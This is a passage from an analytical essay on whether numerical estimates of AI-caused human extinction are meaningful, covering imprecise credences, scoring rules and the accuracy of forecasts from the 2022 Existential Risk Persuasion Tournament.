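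That reply suits extinction, since bets on it are hypothetical anyway. But it doesn't work against someone who refuses to name a price, because a bookmaker can't sell a losing combination of bets to a person who buys nothing. To persuade her, the defender needs some reason for assigning a probability at all.

### What a percentage adds to words

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2024 essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that an event can have a meaningful probability even if it has never happened. He imagines a team of experts who study every plan for reaching Mars and conclude that a landing before 2050 is very unlikely. Nobody would object to that report, but "very unlikely" also describes people reaching Pluto by 2050, or reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. A space agency might make different plans for a 5% chance and a 25% chance,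 and "unlikely" covers both. Alexander sees whole percentages as just a vocabulary of about 100 words that everyone ranks in the same order.

A product manager at Metaculus made the same argument in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, using the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters had put the probability at 34% in mid-December. They put it at 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Biden's phrase fits all three figures, so someone who heard only that phrase each time would not have known that the danger seemed to be growing. The product manager added that Narayanan and Kapoor make vague forecasts too. They suggest that restricting AI could increase the risk from it, and a policymaker would want to know by how much.

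The usual objection is that a number implies more precision than the forecaster has. Anyone who gave the chance of a Mars landing as 45.11782% would sound absurd, so it is fair to ask why 45% is better. Alexander cites research finding that even the second digit of skilled forecasters' percentages was informative, though most of their questions resolved within about a year. National security officials also worry that precise figures could bias readers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, note that people often use this worry to defend vague wording but have rarely tested it. Vague words also express an estimate, as Michael Anissimov argued, and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman made much the same point in a talk reported in Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*.

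Alexander also answers the objection that a one-off event has no true probability for a forecaster to find. Suppose that Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Biden will be impeached. Events that the team rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would independently arrive at a similar figure, and the figure would rise or fall sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on such figures would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If a critic still insists that 17% isn't "really" the probability, Alexander offers to call it the "shmrobability" and keep using it in the same way.

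This is a good answer to the claim that such numbers are meaningless. It helps less with AI, because the number deserves its special status only if it has those properties. Alexander puts his own "shmrobability" that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%. Nobody can check whether events of that kind happen 20% of the time, no trader has profited from the figure, and good forecasters did not converge in the 2022 tournament. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than ones about impeachment. But a critic can accept that his 20% has a clear meaning and still deny that anyone should rely on it.

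Some critics accuse people of using probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander replies that a probability is the output of reasoning, which may have taken hundreds of hours or two seconds. Citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of global catastrophe is, he says, like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. From either statement, a listener learns that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing, and where to look for them, though neither is itself an argument. Alexander is right that the two statements are of the same type, but the one about climatologists should persuade more, because climatologists have tested their models against a long series of measurements and largely agree with one another.

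### Is complete ignorance worth 50%?

Alexander denies that a probability has to show how much its author knows. He asks for the chance of heads in three cases: a fair coin; a coin that seems biased, though nobody knows towards which side; and an unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes he has split into two groups and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The answer is 50% each time, although the listener knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. The figure describes how likely the two outcomes are relative to each other, and Alexander says that people who want to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

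A probability of 50% doesn't show how much new evidence should change it. Suppose a fair coin and a coin biased towards an unknown side both start with a 50% chance of heads, and each then lands heads three times in a row. The chance of a fourth head is still 50% for the fair coin. If the biased coin lands on its favoured side nine times in ten, its chance of a fourth head is now almost 90%, because three heads are 729 times as likely if it favours heads as if it favours tails.

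Alexander moves from his coins to a stronger claim, that someone with "zero knowledge" about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. But if she has no reason to favour any outcome, her probability depends on how she divides up the outcomes, even when she learns nothing new. If she lists two, destruction and survival, 50% seems natural. If she lists three (AI destroys humanity, AI takes control and leaves people alive, or people stay in control), the probability of destruction is one third. If she instead divides destruction into sudden and gradual and leaves survival whole, it is two thirds.

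A bookmaker could exploit this. He describes two outcomes and sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if destruction occurs. Then he describes three outcomes and buys the ticket back for 34 cents, which is more than she now thinks it is worth. She has lost 16 cents and no longer has a ticket. So the rule "share the probability equally among the outcomes" violates the consistency requirement that justified credences, unless something determines how to list the outcomes.

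In the case of the mystery process, the listener can give heads a 50% chance because she knows that Alexander assigned the labels arbitrarily. However lopsided the process is, "heads" was as likely to end up on the probable group as on the improbable one. "Destruction" and "survival" are not arbitrary labels, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

Little of Alexander's case depends on the mistake, because he doesn't think anyone is completely ignorant about AI. People know that the world has lasted for a very long time and that most technologies don't destroy it, which he says should make the starting probability low. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so they shouldn't count it as an average technology. They have to judge how far above average its risk is, so neither 50% nor 1% is a neutral default.

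### A mistake that numbers reveal

The Metaculus product manager illustrated the use of explicit numbers with an example of two people who disagree about AI. The sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, and the worrier puts it at 10%. They consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the U.S. power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise his estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worrier thinks it is 80% likely and would move only to 10.2%.

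The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. By his own account there is a 1% chance of an attack, and after an attack the risk of extinction would be 0.1%. The chance of an attack followed by extinction is therefore

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. That is ten times the total risk he started with, even if the risk without an attack is zero. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 million if an attack happens and AI then causes extinction, which he should value at $10. A ticket that pays $1 million if AI causes extinction in any way at all is worth only $1 to him. Yet the $1 ticket pays in every case in which the $10 ticket does. A bookmaker who sold him the narrow ticket and bought the broad one from him would make at least $9.

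To be consistent, he could move to at most one in 10,000 after an attack, or start from at least one in 100,000. The reply describes his change as tenfold, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase. A tenfold change, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent. The worrier's numbers are consistent, but they also imply that ten years without a serious attack should reassure her slightly, which the example doesn't mention. If 80% of the time she ends up at 10.2%, she must end up at 9.2% the other 20% of the time for the average to be 10%.

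The error is small, and the person who made it works with probabilities for a living. If the sceptic had said that the risk was negligible but that a major cyberattack would make him much more concerned, he might have contradicted himself in the same way, but no reader could have found the contradiction. Readers can catch it only because the numbers are explicit, which is a better reason to state numbers than the one the example was meant to illustrate.

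The reply describes another use for conditional estimates of this kind. It quotes James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 election from U.S. contests held before the electoral system changed in 1804. Acton thought people should try anyway, partly because forecasting makes them ask what would raise or lower the odds, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. A policymaker could learn from the answers which events to watch for or prevent, even if she ignored the overall probability.

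### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these calculations assume that the forecaster knows what the possibilities are. One critic of explicit probabilities, who is otherwise sympathetic to them, imagines two poker players. The first knows the game and does well to calculate the odds that an opponent has a better hand. The second has never heard of poker, or of a deck of cards. He could also list some possibilities and assign each a probability, but he would do better to ask what the rules are. The critic suspects that AI forecasters are often in the second player's position, and that using numbers keeps them from noticing. Two people may argue over whether a risk is 3% or 30% when they really disagree about how AI development works, and adjusting the percentages will not settle that disagreement.

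The poker player can ask someone to explain the rules. Nobody can do the same for advanced AI before it is built, and people will have to make some decisions about it before then. The example supports spending more effort on understanding how a catastrophe would happen and less on refining its probability. It doesn't show that a player who must bet before learning the rules would do better without any estimate.

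Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) state the objection more precisely in *Dark Speculation*. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with the most advanced AI, people can't even complete the list. They contrast this with a new drug, where doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. Some harms from AI may be of kinds that nobody has imagined. When outcomes are indeterminate in this way, they write, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning".

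That is too strong if the question is about extinction as such. "No humans are alive in 2100" is a clear description, and a person can have a credence in it without knowing all the ways it might come true, just as a doctor can estimate a patient's chance of dying within ten years without listing every possible cause. Working out the credence is harder for extinction. The doctor has records of how many similar patients died from any cause, but a forecaster of extinction has no such records, so she may go through the possible routes one at a time. If she finds four and gives each 0.5%, she gets about 2%, plus whatever she adds for routes she hasn't thought of. She can't work out from her list whether to add 0.1% or 10%. She may also have overlooked inventions or institutions that would block the routes she did list, so even the 2% could be too high.

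Carpenter and colleagues still want numerical estimates. They propose that one team keep inventing detailed catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, so that fewer harms remain unimagined. They model this on an exercise in which a U.S. government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. No such attack has happened, but because the scenario specifies the wind and the site, an insurer can work out which of its customers would be affected.

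The exercise asked mainly for losses, however, and the new proposal also needs probabilities, which are harder to estimate usefully for detailed scenarios. The chance of that exact bomb on that corner at that hour is almost zero, but a government wants to know the chance of *some* attack of roughly that kind. The underwriters would have to decide how broad a class of events each scenario represents, and their answer could change the probability by a factor of thousands. Scenarios can add outcomes to the list, but their probabilities would still be matters of judgement.

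### Ranges instead of points

People who find a single number too precise can give a range, as Amodei did with 10% to 25%. Philosophers call such a credence imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains it with an imaginary committee whose members each assign an exact probability to every claim. The person's credence is the whole set of the members' probabilities. If the most optimistic member puts extinction at 1% and the most pessimistic at 20%, the person's credence spans that range. When evidence arrives, each member updates on it separately.

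Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief given as ranges, but offers an example of their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. The evidence doesn't seem to support a 54% chance that the next object is toothpaste over 18% or 91%, and thinking faster would not help, so a range such as 10% to 80% looks more honest. James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that ranges are "the proper response to unspecific evidence" and that a rational person with such evidence should not give an exact figure. On this view, a critic who refuses to put a single number on extinction may be reasoning better than someone who gives one.

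People's choices sometimes fit a range of probabilities better than a single number. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they had exact credences, the first choice would mean that they thought red more likely than blue, and the second would mean the opposite. If their credence in blue is instead a range from 0 to 2/3, a dislike of unknown odds explains both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a rival explanation, that people are used to being cheated and suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the unknown proportions.

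Elga's objection is that a person with a range doesn't know how to act on it. Take a claim *H* for which her range is 10% to 80%, and offer her two bets in quick succession, having told her about both in advance:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Whoever takes both bets is certain to gain $5. A person with an exact credence *p* expects to gain 15 − 25*p* dollars from Bet A, so she takes it if *p* is below 0.6. She expects to gain 25*p* − 10 dollars from Bet B, so she takes it if *p* is above 0.4. She therefore takes at least one of them, whatever the value of *p*. But members of the imaginary committee disagree about each bet, with expectations ranging from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50 for Bet A, and from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10 for Bet B. If a person may refuse any bet on which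 her committee is divided, she may refuse both and turn down a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, though he admits he has no further argument for readers who disagree.

The Dutch book argument did not show that the person who refused to name a price was sure to lose money, but if Elga is right, her refusals can make her miss a sure gain. She could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of her range, 45%, and paying up to $45 for a ticket worth $100. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

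Two years later, Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not rule out one decision rule. A cautious person following this rule chooses the option whose worst expected result is best, and also thinks ahead. If she refuses Bet A, she knows she will refuse Bet B too, since its worst expectation is a loss of $7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, adding Bet B turns a worst expectation of minus $5 into a certain gain of $5, so she will accept Bet B as well. She therefore takes both. The rule has a strange drawback, because people who follow it must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

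Other philosophers attack Elga's premises. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that a person whose credence is a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), even counts choices spread over time as evidence *for* imprecise credences. But forecasters who give ranges are harder to grade. The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster expects the best score only if she reports her real credence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, rely on a proof that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A forecaster can also make herself harder to refute by widening her ranges.

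Total ignorance is no easier to express as a range of probabilities than as 50%. Suppose the range includes every credence between 0 and 1, and some evidence doubles the odds of extinction. A credence of 1% rises to about 2%, and one of about 0.5% rises to 1% and replaces it. Every credence in the range has changed, yet the range still runs from 0 to 1, and no amount of this kind of evidence will narrow it. Anyone who wants to learn from the evidence has to exclude some credences at the start, and may have to defend that choice.

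Wide ranges can also make every choice look equally defensible. Some people argue that the unforeseen effects of our actions leave us no impartial reason to prefer one action to another. A forum user who reposted *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* in 2026 dismissed that argument because it depends on imprecise credences. Even if Elga is right that a perfectly rational person has exact credences, that doesn't settle whose number to use. He allows that two such people might have different credences on the same evidence, so one could be at 1% and the other at 20%. His thesis also leaves open whether the rest of us reason better by copying them.

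### Probability and confidence

Another way to be honest about weak evidence is to keep the single number and describe its support separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability of a claim from an analyst's confidence, meaning how sound she thinks her basis for that probability is. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have done a rigorous study that found an even race, or may not have looked at the race at all. Alexander would tell the listener to ask which. But a newspaper reader can't question everyone on a list of p(doom) figures, so it would help if forecasters described the basis for their numbers when they gave them.

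Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts. The first is the reliability of the evidence, which is how much the estimate depends on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. A doctor may call a rare disease unlikely because few people have it, or because many tests on this patient found no sign of it. Reassuring forecasts, like alarming ones, can depend on prior beliefs. A superforecaster who puts extinction near zero may be relying mostly on how rarely species like ours die out. The second part is the range of reasonable opinion, which is how far other sensible estimates lie from the analyst's own. The third is responsiveness to new information, which is how much the estimate might change with further study.

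Two people who give the same probability can differ greatly in how much new evidence would change it. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% because every theory of AI she takes seriously implies a risk of about 10%. Another gives the same figure because he assigns a 10% chance to a theory on which extinction is certain and a 90% chance to one on which it is impossible. An experiment that showed which of his theories was true would move his estimate to 0% or 100%, but it might not change hers at all. A funder deciding whether to pay for the experiment needs to know which forecaster better describes the state of the evidence, and can't learn that from the 10% figure alone.

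Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two survey experiments to test whether people can use these distinctions. In one, national security professionals recruited through the National War College judged high-stakes decisions, and each part of confidence separately affected their evaluations. In the other, inexperienced participants recruited online told the three parts apart when they made political forecasts. People can therefore use the distinctions, but neither experiment shows that using them leads to better decisions.

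In standard expected utility theory, an analyst's confidence in a probability does not directly affect a choice, because a 10% chance counts the same however the analyst arrived at it. Friedman and Zeckhauser think confidence still matters for the ethics of policy, since many people believe that a government should not harm anyone without concrete evidence. They cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The intelligence reports published before it did not make clear how much the conclusion about nuclear weapons depended on prior beliefs about Saddam Hussein. Michael Morell, a former senior CIA official, said the analysts made a bigger mistake by not asking how confident they were than by reaching the wrong conclusion.

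Four years later, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush about a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden said that it was "of course" part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could find no plant for reprocessing the fuel and no work on a weapon, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive attack only against an imminent threat, and that low confidence made an attack very hard to justify. He decided not to strike, although nobody in the briefing had suggested that the probability of a weapons programme was low.

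## Have such forecasts proved accurate?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction by 2100, but many people who make such forecasts have also predicted nearer events, and the outcomes of some of those events are now known. The richest source of these predictions is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures for AI experts and superforecasters.

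### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier contests, mostly about events less than two years away. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

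The organizers could not wait until 2100 to decide whom to pay, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions, which grades forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue for this method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Each participant gave her own probability and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth, so the best way to guess a careful group's answer is to look for the right one. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. On questions about extinction, more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth, and members of a group who share a mistake can then score well by predicting it.

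In the tournament, extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median forecasts for 2100 were 3% among the AI experts, only 29 of whom answered this question, and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The groups overlapped: a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%.

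*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. Some participants blamed the discussions. On Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, one wrote that only about a third of his group had joined in, and another that the online system did not suit detailed argument. A biology expert said that a policy against sharing dangerous information had kept him from making his case. These accounts are anecdotal, but 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Poor discussion is probably not the whole explanation, since a later study by the institute, focused on AI, traced many of the disagreements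 to differences of worldview that extend well beyond AI.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), it was 0.24%. If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy, this is a reason to believe the lower figures. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

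### The questions that have come due

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the tournament's near-term forecasts. By then 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

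| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On all four questions, the experts had given the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. These ratios are Bayes factors, and their product favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. That overstates the evidence, because the outcomes are not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this affected all four results, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result would.

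Forecasts about climate technology erred in the opposite direction. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had predicted less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI. One would have to know which of the two fields extinction resembles to decide from these results which group to trust about it.

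Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

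Narayanan and Kapoor preferred the superforecasters' estimates of extinction because superforecasters had done better than subject experts in earlier research. These results weaken that reason, since the superforecasters in this tournament were no more accurate than the experts overall and were less accurate about AI.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. One likely reason is that worried and unworried participants expected much the same near future, and if two people make the same predictions for 2024, the outcomes that year cannot show which of them is right about 2100. The tournament's report found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between those most and least concerned about AI.

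A few questions that resolve in 2030 may better show whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were more accurate. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The superforecasters gave this a median probability of 1%, and the AI experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would develop will look much worse, but the answer will be weaker evidence about whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.

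### Older forecasts and moving dates

An earlier set of forecasts gives a similar picture of AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, commissioned them from Metaculus in 2019, for dates between six months and more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on tests of AI systems but overestimated the growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, although that error could be due to chance. About 70% of the forecasts were better than a maximally uncertain guess, but the average score across all the graded forecasts was well below the site's average on comparable questions.

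The claim that forecasters underestimated AI therefore applies mainly to test scores. It will mean less to people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think tests are a poor measure of what AI can do in the world than to people who think a machine that can win a mathematics medal is close to being dangerous.

Over a longer period, forecasters have erred in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND. (Language models did most of the drafting, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) It cites a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". People tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction,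 so those who did this decades ago expected advanced AI too early. The data are limited, and most of the predictions were informal and vague, which makes them hard to grade.

Recent forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is easier to satisfy than many others.

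Forecasters should respond to news, so changing a date isn't a mistake in itself. But a person with consistent credences cannot expect her estimates to move in a particular direction, for the same reason that the worrier in the power-grid example had to end up at 10% on average. If her date for AGI keeps getting earlier, she has either had a run of surprises or been too slow to learn from them. Sarma and colleagues find the change more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved the same way. These methods are less independent than they look, since the people who use them all watch the same new AI systems.

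The dates also depend on the question. In the survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116. Part of the difference is reasonable, because employers may take a long time to adopt machines that can already do the work. Other differences are contradictory, because an event cannot be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which they defined as world economic output growing by more than 15% in a year. They also asked for the probability of such growth by 2100. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the AI experts' medians were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100, while the superforecasters' were 3.8% and 3%.

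Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too. The survey did not pay respondents for accuracy, and they may have answered quickly. Still, the AI experts' estimate was three times as high when the question described the same event as "transformative AI" with a deadline 30 years earlier. Some of their answers must have been badly wrong, but the survey results don't show which.

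Sarma and colleagues conclude that little of the evidence needed to test AGI forecasting exists. AGI had not arrived when they wrote, so nobody could check how well calibrated forecasts of it were. Few independent teams had tried to reproduce the most influential models. AI researchers know the subject but are not trained in forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on whether knowledge of AI or training in forecasting matters more. They also note that forecasts can change what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Warnings can slow it down, and a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm.

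### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even if forecasters built up a long record on AI, it wouldn't expose someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, even for an event whose probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions each must answer for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

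G differs from F on only one question in 100, and then by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, this costs her an average of about 0.000025 a question. Under the Brier score it costs her about 0.0000003. Luck matters far more, because the score on a single question typically varies by about 0.3. Averaging over *N* questions reduces the effect of luck to about

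0.3/√*N*.

This is as small as G's disadvantage only once *N* reaches around a hundred million for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate tiny risks is "empirically undetectable".

Those enormous numbers depend on the test's design. If F and G answer the same questions, luck affects both equally on 99 questions in every 100, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only the 1,000 or so questions about events with a probability below 1% help distinguish F from G, so a test made up entirely of such events would need only about 1,000 questions.

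A serious exaggeration would show up even sooner. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If she was right about all of them, the chance of this was

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%, so it is fair to suspect that her probabilities were too high. A forecaster who said 3% each time would come under the same suspicion after about 100 events, and one who said 0.38% after about 790.

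Nobody has 300 suitable events. They would have to be rare, independent and quick to resolve, and similar enough to human extinction by AI for the result to matter. A good record on dam failures and military coups would show that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate small probabilities in general, but the election forecaster who predicts an alien landing might have such a record too. Serious accidents involving AI would be more relevant, but many of them would share causes, so 300 questions about systems from the same few companies might provide no more information than a dozen independent ones.

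The test also cannot reliably distinguish between very small probabilities. If each of the 300 events had a true probability of 0.1%, there would be a 74% chance that none of them happened. A forecaster who said 0.1% and one who said one in a million could both pass easily, although their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

The formula that predicted no change did so well partly because the 38 graded questions from the 2022 tournament included many unlikely events that did not happen. This doesn't show that the participants overestimated those events. When an unlikely event fails to occur, a formula that rules it out scores better than a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance, even if 2% was exactly right. The formula would score much worse than the forecaster if the event occurred, but 38 questions may be too few to include such a case.

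### Are the estimates inflated?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer several reasons to expect exaggeration, even if the forecasting record cannot measure it. Some people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. In the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction, and they may keep the beliefs they arrived with because evidence about AI risk is scarce.

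The tournament gives some support to the claim about selection. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which aims to do as much good as possible and in which many people worry about extinction. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and disease, as one would expect if the estimates partly reflected a general view of how dangerous the world is. But the people who attended such meetings may have joined the movement because they found its arguments convincing, so their presence in the sample doesn't prove that they are wrong.

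The results on capabilities fit this account less well. People who enter a field because they believe in its power, and hear that belief repeated every day, should overestimate how fast it will advance. But the tournament's experts gave the four AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of only 24.6%, and the more sceptical superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Selection might still inflate estimates of danger without inflating estimates of progress, but the cause would then have to be something other than an exaggerated belief in AI's power.

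Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, whereas one who overestimates a tiny risk loses very little. They infer that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. But reporting a probability above her actual credence always lowers her expected score. If her credence is one in a million and she reports 1%, her expected loss is about a thousand times her expected gain, although the net loss is only about 0.01 per question.

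They add in a footnote that an uncertain forecaster does best to report the mean of her range, though the median may be closer to what she really believes. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or 1%, the median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 0.34%, which is 34 times as high. If she faced many such risks and her uncertainty was well judged, about 0.34% of them would occur, so a decision-maker who used 0.01% would prepare for far too few.

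The format of the question may affect estimates more than any of these incentives. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people gave much lower probabilities of extinction when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the difference at six orders of magnitude, as between 1% and one in 100 million, and suspected that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99. Another reader thought that the very unlikely events given as examples in the odds version might have lowered its answers. An employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. He expected it to be weaker for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had checked this when he wrote. If answering in odds had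 lowered the AI experts' median even a hundredfold, their 3% would have become 3 in 10,000.

Some skilled forecasters give higher estimates than the tournament's superforecasters did. In January 2023 the team Samotsvety put a 31% chance on AGI by 2030, using a definition based on a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. A commenter on the announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding recent records, including Samotsvety, also saw more risk from AI than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with it. The pattern is still a reason not to assume that 0.38% represents the view of good forecasters in general.

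Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there may be reasons why forecasters underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the people who want restrictions have to justify the estimates. Who has to argue the case doesn't determine whether the true risk is above or below the published figures. Selection and question wording may well have raised some of those figures, but nobody knows by how much, and the forecasts of AI's test performance that could be graded were too low.

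### From test scores to extinction

AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected, which might justify raising their estimates of extinction. The survey after the tournament gives some idea of by how much. In it, 78 superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

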